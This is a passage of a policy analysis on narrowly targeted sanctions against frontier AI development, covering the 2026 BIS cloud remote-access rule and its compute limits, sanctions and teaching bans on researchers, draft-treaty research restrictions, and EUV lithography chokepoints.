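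Many companies assumed that renting computing power from export-controlled chips was legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon appeared regularly among the ten largest importers of these chips. Smugglers probably moved some of them on to China, but a company that could apparently rent computing power legally had less reason to smuggle.

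Rented chips are in one respect easier to deny than sold ones. A ban on sales leaves installed chips running, but a cloud provider can cut off a customer's rented chips the same day, or cap how many that customer gets, without interrupting service to a hospital that uses the same data center.

The provider can also learn something about the work without reading the customer's data. A large training run keeps thousands of chips exchanging data almost constantly for weeks. A chatbot's workload rises and falls with its users' day, and most of the data its chips exchange stays within small groups. These signs are useful but not conclusive. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from their scores, so much of that training looks like a model answering customers.

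### What the November 2026 rule requires

On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they couldn't buy. It took effect three days later. The rule calls AI "super intelligence", as a presidential order now requires, but it covers ordinary AI chips such as the H100 and is unrelated to a treaty on superintelligence.

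An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

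The limit applies to what these companies rent, however large the data centre is. A centre with 20,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without a licence, but not 800. A smaller centre may need a licence even for rentals well below the limit. BIS says an older rule applies wherever a restricted company uses more than half of a centre's computing power, so a centre with 100 chips couldn't rent 60 to a Chinese clinic without a licence.

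The requirement also applies after the chips are delivered. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer. BIS treats the new use as a transfer within Malaysia, even though the chips stay in the same rack. The operator therefore needs a licence, even if another company imported the chips, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

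Because the test is ownership, it covers some unlikely companies. Volvo Cars is based in Sweden, but its majority owner, Geely, is Chinese, so Volvo would presumably count as restricted, while the Shanghai office of a German carmaker would not.

A data centre may also need a licence if its customer is an intermediary, such as a Singaporean firm that trains models for a Chinese company, helps to train them or merely provides them. The last category could include a European firm whose finished chatbot many Chinese businesses use, if serving them takes more than 12 million TPP. The rule could therefore cover much more than frontier training.

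Exporters have to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before the sale. Without this presumption, an exporter could stay within the law by asking no questions.

Data centres that already served restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that applying by then is not enough. The deadline applies to centres that provide a "significant volume" of computing power, which the rule does not define. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that the term probably includes anything above 12 million TPP.

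A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers chips sent to these countries unusually likely to reach forbidden users. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt as long as the supplier reports to BIS every month. According to the National Law Review (2026), the reports must name the parties, their parents and any further users, and give the product, its TPP and the quantity.

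This part affects people who have no connection with a restricted company. The rule also abolished the Biden-era exception for small orders, so a Brazilian university that orders a few H100s may need a licence. The university can still rent computing power from an American company's data centre in Brazil, which needs no licence to receive chips. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. These would affect goods unrelated to computing, much as sanctions on Iran expanded from centrifuge parts to oil.

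Yet the data-centre limit doesn't apply inside the United States. Chips in Virginia haven't been exported, so BIS has nothing to license, and the rule's text would let a Chinese company rent them. American investigators can watch a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Johor, but a coalition trying to stop frontier training would still have to close this gap.

### Can BIS regulate a service?

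BIS gets its power over exports from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale doubts that the act authorizes everything in the new rule. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend its authority to cloud services, which suggests it thought the existing law was not enough. The bill has some support in both parties but has not become law.

The rule tries to avoid the problem by attaching the licence to the hardware, so that BIS is regulating what people may do with an American chip, as it has long done for other goods. This is fairly convincing when an exporter ships new chips to a centre knowing that the centre will rent them to a Chinese developer. It is less convincing when an operator in Thailand changes customers and BIS calls that a transfer.

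BIS also maintains that its 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals, and it has invited companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier data-centre arrangements "significant but contestable". Cloud companies had relied on earlier advice that computing services were outside the rules, and BIS's claims are hard to reconcile with that advice.

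The government may have been divided over whether to issue the rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement. None of this shows that a state can't control cloud services. Congress could settle the question of authority with a new law. Other members of a sanctioning coalition would need their own laws, because BIS can follow chips abroad only if they are subject to American rules.

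### What 12 million TPP can do

The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Nvidia's newer GB300 systems are much denser, so three racks fall just short of the limit and a fourth exceeds it.

At 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s would perform this many operations in 100 days:

758 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴

A frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take one allocation of this size 52 years, and finishing it in 100 days would require about 190 such allocations working together.

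Most ordinary companies would stay under the limit. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 758 of them cost about $13 million a year, more than most firms would spend on computing. A government that cared only about training runs of this size could set a much higher limit, because even with ten times as many chips, a customer would need more than five years to finish one.

BIS chose a low limit because it wants to prevent more than frontier training. The rule refers to the "training or running of advanced SI models". It lists dangers such as cyber-espionage and help with weapons design, and a finished model can contribute to both.

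For a company that runs models, 758 chips is not many. The model with 500 billion parameters in the earlier example needs about 10¹² operations per token. If the chips reach 20% of their peak speed while serving customers, 758 of them can handle about 13 billion tokens a day, enough for 1.3 million people who each use 10,000 tokens a day. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token could serve several times as many people, but a popular chatbot would still exceed the limit.

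On the same assumptions, a service that handled two trillion tokens a day would need about 116,000 H100s, compared with 145,000 for the frontier run. No limit on the number of chips can separate a customer answering the public's questions from one training a new model when they are so similar in size.

Lowering the limit on training compute makes it harder to spare ordinary customers. With 758 H100s, a customer could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 38 days. To keep a customer from reaching it in a year, a provider would have to allow no more than about 79 H100s, or ten servers. Many more ordinary customers rent at that scale.

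### The exemption for recommenders

The rule exempts one kind of work from its licence requirement, "commercial recommender systems". This software uses information such as past purchases and searches to choose which products an online shop displays or which videos appear next on a phone. The largest of these systems need many chips, but BIS says that recommender systems don't pose the same threat to national security.

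To qualify, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" commercial products, services or content. It can't generate text, images, audio, video or software. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, it can't even incorporate a model that can generate new content. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS.

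Social media and e-commerce companies are likely to benefit from the exemption, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out. Chinese companies own several of the world's largest video and shopping apps and need computing power close to their foreign users. Without the exemption, those users would soon have noticed the rule's effects.

The exemption is an attempt to spare a civilian use, and it shows that a regulator can write such an exemption. But the use it spares is commercially important, which isn't the same as being socially important. Software that looks for tumours in X-rays, detects fraud or forecasts the weather gets no exemption, because it neither generates content nor recommends products. Most users of such software depend on the 12 million TPP limit for protection instead.

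| Hypothetical Chinese customer of a large foreign data centre | H100s rented | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital group reading X-rays | 50 | Below the limit |
| Online shop ranking its products | 5,000 | Exempt, if reported |
| Weather service making forecasts | 5,000 | Licence needed |
| Company running a chatbot | 5,000 | Licence needed |
| Developer training a frontier model | 145,000 | Licence needed |

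The table assumes that each customer is the only restricted one in the building. It also leaves out mixed uses, where the exemption is hard to apply. An online shop might use 5,000 chips for its recommender and another 100 for a shopping assistant that writes answers. It is unclear whether the shop would lose the exemption for all 5,100 chips or only have to count the 100. Legal 500 lists the specifics of the exemption among the questions the rule leaves open.

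The distinction may also become harder to draw as recommenders change. Some companies now build them on the Transformer, the architecture used for language models. A shop that used a language model to read product descriptions would apparently fall outside the exemption, even if customers saw only a list of products. If most large recommenders come to work this way, the exemption will cover fewer of them unless BIS loosens the definition.

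Somebody also has to check that an exempt customer does what it claims. A customer with 5,000 chips for its recommender system could load different software at night and train a model. Running eight hours a night for a month at 40% of peak speed, the chips could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, far less than a frontier run but well over the draft treaty's limit. A provider might notice the change if it measured traffic between chips, but not if it only kept a signed statement from the customer.

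### Finding the same customer behind many accounts

A frontier developer that wanted to stay under the limit could spread its work over about 190 allocations. Whether the rule would stop it depends on how BIS adds them up.

BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them so that they work as one. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit by placing 700 chips in each of ten connected buildings. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the rule doesn't make clear whether separate restricted customers count together.

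Both readings cause problems. If BIS adds all restricted customers together, 100 small Chinese firms renting eight chips each count as 800 chips, so their provider needs a licence even though none of them could train anything near the frontier. A large cloud company with linked sites around the world would pass the limit almost immediately. If BIS counts each customer separately, small firms are safe, but a developer could stay under the limit by renting through 190 companies that appear unrelated. Counting separately is the better choice for a sanction on frontier training, provided someone can find out which customers are connected.

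Providers can already look for signs that accounts are linked, such as a shared owner, bank account or staff, or jobs that start together and run the same software. BIS expects data centres to check both direct and indirect ownership, partly so that companies can't escape the rule by spinning off subsidiaries. A front company whose owner on paper is a local businessman would be harder to catch.

A developer could also rent from 190 different providers. Each would see one modest customer and have no reason to suspect that it was renting elsewhere. Anyone could notice the pattern only if providers reported large customers to a common authority. The monthly reports under the new rule wouldn't reveal it, because they record who receives chips in the five countries but not everyone who later rents them.

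Scattering chips across distant sites would slow the developer's training, because data moves slowly between the sites. If the developer connected the sites well enough to work as one, BIS might consider them linked. But not all of a project's work needs a single cluster. Researchers can run separate experiments on a few hundred chips at a time, and in the earlier example those experiments used three times as much computing power as the final run. A developer could rent scattered chips for the experiments and save its own large cluster for the final run.

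Customer checks are therefore more likely to stop the final run than the research behind it. They also have to be quick, but the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, has been slow. American officials opened it in 2024 over possible violations of export controls. According to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), they asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and visited the company with Singaporean police that June. A joint government statement in November 2026 still announced no charges. Closing an account requires less proof than a criminal case, but a developer could have completed several 100-day frontier runs in that period.

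### When suppliers cut customers off

A supplier doesn't have to wait for the government to finish. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, the same month as the visit. The government's statement doesn't give Nvidia's reasons. A quick private decision like this is useful for stopping frontier training because the supplier can act on a suspicion that would never stand up in court. But a company that has done nothing wrong may get no official notice and have nobody to appeal to.

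The new rule gives suppliers more reason to be cautious. An exporter that sells to a secretive data centre risks a penalty. If it refuses, it loses only one sale, and with chips in short supply it can probably sell them to someone else the same week. Banks faced a similar choice over Iranian customers and often turned away legal business. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule may affect companies that own, finance or supply data centres, even in allied countries.

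Data centres may respond by dropping all Chinese-owned customers, including those far below the limit. Counting each customer's chips, tracing its owners and asking about its own customers takes work, and a clinic that rents 20 chips brings in little money to pay for it. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the chips that serve restricted companies separate from the rest. That would make the limit easier to measure, though smaller operators may find it simpler to have no such customers.

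The 90-day deadline could interrupt services abruptly. For instance, a Chinese-owned company that runs a translation service from Singapore may have thousands of business users who have never heard of BIS. If its data centre has no licence by 17 February, the centre must stop supplying the company with computing above the limit or risk losing access to new American chips. The rule does not specify what happens to a centre that applies in time but gets no answer.

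BIS can prevent much of this harm through licensing. It has promised to review applications for data centres case by case, so it could approve the weather service and the translation company while refusing a developer that is building a frontier model. That would come closer to denying frontier training alone than the limit or the exemption does. But BIS has not said which factors it will consider. Officials choosing between these applicants would also need to know what their chips were doing, and the rule imposes no general duty on data centres to measure this.

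## Can AI researchers be sanctioned without cutting off a country's science?

A frontier AI project needs engineers as well as chips. A coalition could try to deprive it of engineers by sanctioning named individuals, refusing visas and teaching, barring the coalition's own citizens from helping, or cutting off universities. These measures range from ones that affect a few dozen people to ones that affect almost anyone who studies engineering.

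### From single names to whole universities

Sanctions on named individuals affect the fewest bystanders. The sanctioning government publishes a person's name, freezes any assets they hold under its jurisdiction and usually forbids its banks and companies to deal with them. In 2006, the annex to UN Security Council Resolution 1737 named twelve Iranians, mostly managers and officers in the nuclear and missile programmes.

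Visa bans usually cover whole categories of people. In May 2020, President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that supported China's policy of merging civilian and military technology. A student could therefore lose a visa because of what other people at the same university did. By September, the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas.

A government can also restrict its own citizens. In October 2022, alongside its first controls on AI chips, BIS required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if no American goods were involved. ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rule. A year later, BIS exempted people working for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries, so the rule now mainly affects Americans who work for Chinese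 firms. This kind of restriction doesn't cut off Chinese science, but it can only deny China skills that it gets from abroad.

Measures against a university are much less precise. In 2020, the US government put the Harbin Institute of Technology on its list of restricted foreign buyers because of its work for China's armed forces. The institute then lost access to MATLAB, software for calculations and graphs that engineering students around the world use for coursework. The listing applied to the whole university, so students doing civilian work such as bridge design would have lost the software along with those working on missiles.

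### The Dutch ban on Iranian students

In Resolution 1737, the Security Council also asked governments to prevent specialised teaching of Iranians in subjects that would help with sensitive nuclear work or with missiles to carry nuclear weapons. It left governments to decide which subjects those were.

In 2008, the Dutch government barred Iranian nationals from five sites and several master's programmes. According to DutchNews' *Ban on Iranian students is discriminatory, says supreme court* (2012), the University of Twente refused all students from Iran for a time, arguing that it couldn't keep them out of open lectures. No other country had imposed such a ban, according to a broadcaster's report cited in DutchNews' *Iranian students face discrimination* (2010).

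A student, a doctoral candidate and a professor, all Dutch citizens of Iranian origin, challenged the ban in court. They won in February 2010 and again on appeal, according to *Gerechtshof*, a press release about the appeal on berthub.eu. But the rulings protected only the people who had sued. The government kept applying the ban to other Iranians while it appealed to the Supreme Court, according to a document from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

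In December 2012, the Supreme Court held that the ban broke the rule against discrimination in the European Convention on Human Rights, as the university magazine Univers reported. The government had argued that it couldn't carry out the UN resolution without distinguishing by nationality, but the court found this unconvincing because other countries had managed it. The case also raised the harder question of how a state should choose between a duty to the UN and other international obligations when they conflict, which Busstra (2014) discusses in *The Thin Line Between Deference and Indifference*.

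Sanctions also affected Iranians with no connection to nuclear subjects. In 2012, staff at Delft University of Technology told students that the immigration service had stopped deciding residence applications from Iranians because of new EU sanctions, according to Jadaliyya's *Sanctions Against Iranian Students in the Netherlands*. The freeze also covered people joining their families.

The government changed its rule in November 2013 with the *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Staatscourant, 2013). Students of every nationality now needed an exemption, but in far fewer subjects. The new list had six entries, all at Delft, including reactor physics, hypersonic aerodynamics and a student rocket project. The rule did not cover bachelor's degrees. A teaching ban can therefore be very narrow if officials know which few courses matter.

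### Whole disciplines

The Security Council used much broader terms for North Korea. Resolution 2270, adopted in March 2016, required governments to prevent specialised teaching of North Koreans in disciplines that could contribute to nuclear weapons or missiles, according to the United Nations. Resolution 2321, adopted that November, added advanced materials science and several kinds of engineering. The combined list, in a legal text reproduced by Better Regulation, includes "advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences", which could cover much of what an AI engineer learns. Governments also had to suspend most scientific and technical cooperation, although Resolution 2321 exempted medical exchanges.

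North Korea sends few students abroad, so applying the list to them had little effect on other countries' universities. China had more than 250,000 students at American universities in the 2024–25 academic year, and applying the same list to them would disrupt science in both countries.

The Dutch government used similar language when it restored its restrictions on teaching in March 2026, after the UN sanctions on Iran returned. The new list, in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken van 26 februari 2026* (2026), has fourteen entries, and the first eleven match the North Korean list almost word for word. It includes fields as broad as advanced electrical engineering, although the physics of enrichment has not changed since 2013.

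Dutch officials rejected only fifteen of the more than 2,000 exemption requests that universities sent them over five years, fewer than 1%, according to Ad Valvas' *Knowledge embargo* (2026). They now judge each request against sanctions concerning North Korea, Belarus, Iran and the war in Ukraine (Government of the Netherlands, *How do I apply for an exemption from the knowledge embargo?*). The rejection figures leave out students who gave up or went elsewhere, so the harm is probably greater than fifteen refusals. Even so, a broad list with individual exemptions can let most teaching continue.

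Governments can also withdraw exemptions for reasons that have little to do with sensitive knowledge. In August 2026, the US Treasury suspended five general licences for dealings with Iran, affecting education, academic exchanges and conferences, according to the University of California's *OFAC Suspends Key Iran-Related Authorizations Affecting Academic Activities* (2026). The suspension also affected sports exchanges, which have no bearing on uranium enrichment.

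### How many researchers matter?

A person's field of study is a poor guide to whether they can build a frontier model, because very few people who study computer science ever work on one. In the commentary on their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues give estimates for groups of very different sizes.

| Group | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| People one laboratory head would trust to develop a frontier model | Under 150 |
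| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People attending top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The smallest figure, 150, comes from a 2025 interview with David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI research lab. It is one executive's impression of how many people he would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute", which is a stricter test than whether they could do the work. Published reports on three Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, list 544 contributors in total. If only a quarter of them were essential, these three projects would account for 136 of Luan's 150.

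The figure of 5,000 has a firmer basis. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named for six leading models, a total of 2,708, and allowed for companies that don't list contributors. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers relevant to frontier development.

A government could manage a sanctions list of 150 people, or even 5,000, since the US Treasury's main list already has well over 10,000 entries. Choosing the names is harder, because contributor lists rarely show who was essential, and a company can stop publishing them once its staff face sanctions. The sanctioning states would also miss capable engineers in ordinary firms who had never worked on a frontier model.

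### When the researchers already live there

Individual sanctions are most useful against a project that depends on foreigners. If a government with little AI expertise recruited 100 engineers from abroad, the engineers' home countries could order them to stop, much as the United States restricted Americans working in Chinese chipmaking. The government would then have to train replacements, which could take years, while the country's hospitals and universities would lose nothing.

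A state whose own citizens can build the model has much less to fear from sanctions on researchers. An engineer who earns a salary at home and owns nothing abroad can keep working after a foreign government freezes her assets. She loses access to foreign conferences and the chance of a job overseas. That prospect might discourage a student from joining the project, but the student's own government could make up for it with higher pay.

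A visa ban could help the project by making it harder for its engineers to leave. Scher and colleagues would allow visa bans against holdouts but would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A coalition would have to keep the ban from turning away the people it most wanted to attract.

The end of the Cold War provides a precedent for attracting researchers. In 1992, the United States authorised up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons or other high technology. Two years later, a new international centre began funding peaceful work for nuclear researchers who had stayed. Both programmes reduced the supply of weapons expertise without restricting ordinary teaching. But many Soviet scientists had lost their pay and were free to travel, while a rich government determined to build frontier AI could pay its engineers well and take away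 their passports.

All these measures would also become less effective as AI systems took over research. Scher expects this shift to be well advanced within several years. A project could then copy AI systems instead of recruiting researchers, and computing power would be the main resource that sanctions could still deny it.

### Restricting the research itself

Scher and colleagues want governments to restrict research as well as chips. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in less than six years a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the treaty's limit, could produce a model as capable as one that takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations today.

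Article VIII of their draft covers research that would significantly improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computing needed to develop it. It also covers methods for training models outside monitored data centres, better AI chips, and better ways to make them. Officials would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. Members could not fund, teach, supervise or publish prohibited research. Scientists could still work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling, as long as their work did not advance AI's general abilities.

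*Article VIII*, another version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, defines restricted research more broadly. It covers improvements to frontier methods that make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use, and all research into forms of AI beyond machine learning. Taken literally, this includes much of ordinary computer science. A student who found a way to train small models on a gaming computer would be doing restricted research even if the models only sorted photographs.

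The narrower definition avoids many such cases, but officials would have to predict where a piece of research might lead. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate languages. Scher acknowledges that the effects of research are difficult to predict. If officials approved every translation project, they might miss the next Transformer, but to be sure of catching it they would have to restrict a lot of harmless work.

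Scher and colleagues hope that the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI, even if they have to be "somewhat broad within AI". The articles on chips make this doubtful. Some of the processes used to make AI chips also produce smartphone chips, as Scher and colleagues note elsewhere, so a ban on improving those processes would also slow improvements to phones.

Under Article IX, each member would penalise prohibited research and keep in touch with scientists in neighbouring fields. The United States and China would interview researchers, and inspectors could monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The other version of the article, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds monitoring of researchers' whereabouts. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, automated code reviews, monitoring software on work computers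 and checks before publication. He warns that governments could misuse some of them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

Inspectors would have to watch people this closely because much research needs very little computing. Scher cites a finding that about half the innovations behind two leading models took fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ operations, to develop. Eight H100s running at 40% of peak speed could do that many operations in less than four days. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of this size, and many university departments have one for ordinary work. Researchers need far more chips to test whether an idea works at scale, so inspectors would be more likely to notice those tests.

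A state outside the treaty would not admit the auditors. The members could refuse to teach its students, but the students could still read anything the members' scientists published. To keep new methods from that state, the members would have to stop their own scientists from publishing them, which would restrict science in their own countries first.

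## Do chokepoints such as advanced lithography make narrow sanctions possible?

A coalition that wanted to stop frontier AI without monitoring scientists or cloud customers could target an earlier stage of the supply chain. The most advanced AI chips depend on a machine that only one company sells and that no household, hospital or bank has any use for. The coalition could withhold that machine without having to tell frontier developers from ordinary users. This is the best answer to the claim that AI sanctions can't stay narrow. Even if forbidden and civilian users need the same chips, the sanctions would cover only the tools that make them.

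An advanced lithography machine is a chokepoint, meaning an input with so few suppliers that they can cut off a buyer who has no substitute.

### The machine

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that prints the circuit. A factory coats a disc of silicon, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive chemical, and a machine projects part of the circuit onto it. The factory etches that pattern into the wafer and repeats the process for dozens of layers. Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer lines. The best of the older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre), while newer machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres.

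EUV light is hard to produce and steer. According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), an EUV lithography machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning it into a plasma at about 200,000°C that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors come from the German firm Zeiss and take months to make. Each machine is about as big as a school bus, weighs 180 tons and costs around $250 million.

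The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. It built its first working prototype in 2001, and told Reuters that it then needed nearly two decades and billions of euros before the technology produced commercial chips in 2019. A competitor would have to risk a similar investment for a share of a tiny market. ASML's *Financial performance*, from its annual report for 2025, records sales of 48 EUV machines that year and 44 the year before. ASML also sold 279 deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines in 2025.

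The buyers are a handful of giant chipmakers. heise online's *Lithography systems* lists TSMC, Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron among ASML's customers. heise online also reported that South Korea, home of Samsung and SK Hynix, accounted for 45% of ASML's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, though that figure includes older machines and servicing.

Officials can track 48 lithography machines a year much more easily than millions of chips. A smuggler can fit several H100s in a suitcase, but can't easily hide a machine the size of a bus or keep it running without help. ASML earned a quarter of its 2025 revenue from servicing and upgrading machines it had already sold, which suggests that customers still rely on it after the sale.

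The ban does have to be nearly complete, because one EUV machine can print a large number of chips. Suppose a wafer has room for 60 chips the size of an H100, and 80% of them work. The 145,000 chips in the earlier example of a frontier run would take about 3,000 wafers. If each wafer goes through the machine 20 times and the machine handles 200 wafers an hour, it could do all the EUV printing for the run in under two weeks. The factory would need hundreds of other tools, but a coalition could not ignore the loss of even one EUV machine.

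### Tools before chips

Before Washington restricted AI chips, CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020) compared the possible points of control and ranked chipmaking equipment well ahead of the others.

| Item | Flynn's advice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Make it a high priority | Few makers, based in allied democracies, with products that are hard to copy, steal or hide |
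| AI chips | Restrict only particular users and uses for now | If it can still buy the equipment, a country denied chips will make its own |
| Specialised software, trained algorithms and sensitive military data | Rely on existing controls | Owners already have a commercial reason to protect them |
| General-purpose software, untrained algorithms and most data | Leave them alone | Most of the software is free online, and controls would damage American research |

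American, Japanese and Dutch firms held about 94% of the equipment market, and South Korean and German firms had small shares. Flynn also observed that existing controls on the equipment had not led to much substitution, probably because the tools were hard and expensive to make.

Flynn based the warning about chips on the example of the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. American controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for it, so China used processors of its own design, possibly made with imported equipment. In less than a year and a half, the TaihuLight was the fastest supercomputer in the world, and it remained so for two years. The controls cost Intel hundreds of millions of dollars, which went to its Chinese competitors instead.

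The preference for controlling tools rather than products is much older than AI chips. The Pentagon report *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (Defense Science Board, 1976), often called the Bucy report after its chair, J. Fred Bucy, recommended controls on commercial computers. It also argued that other export controls would be "moot" unless the United States controlled design and manufacturing know-how. A country that learns to make computers can produce as many as it likes and then improve them, instead of having only the ones it buys.

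The report also gives reason to doubt that controls on production will stay narrow, since CoCom's controls grew as American officials began to focus on know-how. A control placed early in the supply chain covers fewer items, but each one is used to make more products.

A good is strategic if the buyer badly needs it and can't replace it, so an EUV lithography machine's lack of military character doesn't weaken the case for withholding it. Armies need boots, but an embargo on boots would achieve nothing because almost any country can make them. Even a good that looks indispensable may have substitutes. In 1943, American bombers attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, which supplied much of German industry. German firms used up their stocks, redesigned machines to need fewer bearings and bought more from Sweden, and arms production kept rising.

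### Withholding machines while selling chips

The case for lithography controls resembles the case for controls on enrichment. A supplier can refuse to sell a country centrifuges but still sell it reactor fuel, so its reactors can keep generating electricity. In principle, the coalition could likewise withhold EUV machines while still selling finished chips to hospitals and banks.

The comparison with nuclear controls doesn't hold for finished chips. A nuclear power station can't turn its fuel into bomb material without a separate enrichment or reprocessing plant, but a data centre can train a frontier model with the chips it already has, whoever made them. The target country therefore doesn't need a lithography machine if the coalition keeps selling it advanced chips.

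To deny frontier training, the coalition also has to withhold chips, which brings all the harm to civilian users that a chip embargo causes. Lithography controls keep the embargo effective by preventing the target from building factories to make its own chips. Flynn's plan to keep selling China most chips, and so keep it dependent on them, would postpone the harm until the coalition had a reason to cut the supply. That delay may be very valuable if the threat alone deters the target, but if the coalition has to carry out the threat, the sanctions are no narrower than an immediate embargo.

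Withholding only EUV machines does little visible damage to ordinary life and is far from economic warfare. The machines print processors for phones and laptops, memory, and some of the chips in driver-assistance systems and hospital scanners. China has never had one because the Dutch government has blocked the sales since 2019. Its people can still buy foreign phones with EUV-made chips, and Huawei launched a new flagship range, the Mate 90, in the autumn of 2026. Reuters' sources say that export restrictions have slowed China's progress toward self-sufficiency in chips and limited Huawei's output of advanced ones. The losses have fallen mainly on chipmakers and on companies that would have used their products, and they build up slowly as the rest of the world moves ahead.

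How much the machines matter also depends on the target. Most countries have no advanced chip factory and no prospect of one, so a coalition could deny them chips without restricting lithography machines. Factories in places such as Taiwan, South Korea and the United States already have EUV machines, so the coalition would have to stop servicing them, which would soon disrupt the supply of phones and computers worldwide. The EUV chokepoint is most useful against a state that could build chip factories but doesn't yet have the machines, which at present mostly means China.

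### Older machines and wider controls

China's chipmakers use DUV as a partial substitute. They can divide a fine pattern into several coarser ones and print these one after another, but each extra pass takes time and can introduce errors. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, makes processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950 on DUV machines. Industry insiders it cites put the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. An analyst at the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese firms can't shrink their circuits any further with these tools.

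Chinese firms bought DUV machines while they could. Their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. By one estimate that the Hindustan Times article cites, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice the number at the end of 2023. China's share of ASML's revenue has since fallen, but Chinese customers still bought a third of the tools, by number, that the company sold in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*.

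The obvious answer is to restrict DUV too. The Dutch government restricted the best DUV machines in 2023, and American legislators now want to go much further. In April 2026, Congressman Michael Baumgartner introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, which his office described in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026) as a way to close gaps in export controls. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it that month.

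The bill would first give the United States 150 days, and in some circumstances up to 90 more, to persuade the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers to match its own restrictions (Zhang, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, 2026). If that failed, the Commerce Department would have to restrict foreign equipment itself. It would do so by claiming jurisdiction over tools that contain American technology, according to *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by the advocacy group FDD Action.

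The restrictions would also cover repairs, software updates and other support. Dutch and Japanese firms can still service equipment in Chinese factories even when they can no longer sell the same model there, and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls this a major gap. The bill names SMIC and two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, and also covers any Chinese factory that makes advanced chips.

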